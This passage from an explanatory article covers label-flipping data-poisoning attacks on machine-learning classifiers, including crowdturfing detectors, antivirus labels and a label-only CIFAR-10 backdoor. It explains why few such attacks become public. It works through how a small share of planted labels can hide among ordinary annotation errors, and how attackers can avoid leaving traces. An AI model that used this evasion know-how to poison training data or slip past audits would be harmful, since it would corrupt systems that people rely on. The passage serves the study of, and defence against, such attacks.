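When the researchers instead put real workers in the "normal" class, the random forest missed fewer workers than the other classifiers did. Its tolerance of wrong labels therefore depended on which class contained them. The earlier tests could not show this because they flipped labels at random across all digits or clothing types. But this second attack would be difficult on Weibo, because the attacker would have to add enough workers to affect a sample drawn from hundreds of millions of users.

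Operators also have reasons not to falsify their records. False entries make it harder for customers to find qualified workers, and a developer can collect records from several sites. Wang and colleagues observed, however, that some sites had begun restricting access to their records by late 2013. Such restrictions can deprive a detector of labels without corrupting any, although a developer could still get labels by posing as a customer and noting which accounts do the work.

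### Ordinary mistakes as cover

To notice an attack, a developer has to distinguish deliberately false labels from ordinary mistakes, which are common even in well-known datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then checked flagged examples by having five crowd workers review each one.

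On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, about 6% for ImageNet's validation set and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These figures are lower bounds because the workers checked only the examples that confident learning had flagged.

An attack can easily add fewer wrong labels than a dataset normally contains. Relabeling the trucks as cars, for example, falsified only 0.5% of the labels on the vehicle recordings. Suppose a developer knows that 3.3% of the labels in a dataset are normally wrong and has experts check a random sample of 500. They should find 16 or 17 errors, give or take four. An attack that makes another 0.5% of the labels wrong raises the expected number to 19, which could easily be chance. The developer would have to check about 5,000 labels for the expected increase to be twice the usual chance variation.

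Checking each labeled class separately may not help either, because the trucks relabeled as "car" made up less than 1% of the training recordings with that label.

An attack is easier to detect when the dataset has few label errors to begin with. Northcutt and his coauthors found 54 label errors among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. If its training labels are equally accurate, the label-only backdoor that flipped 2% of them would raise the expected number of errors in a sample of 500 training labels from about 3 to 13. A developer who noticed the increase would still have to find out whether an attacker, a confused annotator or a software fault had caused it.

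### Why few attacks become public

None of the email or antivirus reports gives both the share of false labels and the resulting change in error. Companies have reasons to withhold these figures, which could embarrass them and help the next attacker. Bursztein advises companies to give as little feedback as possible to attackers who probe a classifier, and the same reasoning applies to publishing detailed reports after an attack. After the 2012 attack on antivirus labels, leading vendors exchanged information at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, according to Kaspersky Lab's 2015 response to the Reuters story.

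Security executives told Reuters that the damage from planted labels is hard to assess, because antivirus software produces false positives for many reasons and companies catch many incidents after only a few customers are affected. A company that quickly corrects a wrong label may never learn whether someone planted it.

Even when a company knows that false reports were deliberate, it may not know who made them. Bursztein warns against blaming whoever benefits, because attackers have also promoted innocent people's content to hide their own involvement or to get those people penalized.

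Several known attacks left obvious traces, such as a burst of files with the same compile time or large groups of accounts that voted alike. An attacker who flips a few dozen well-chosen labels may leave no such trace, so the known cases probably overrepresent large, crude attacks. The number of reports is also a poor guide to how often attacks happen. A single public report could reflect one attack, or 100 attacks of which companies detected ten and disclosed one.
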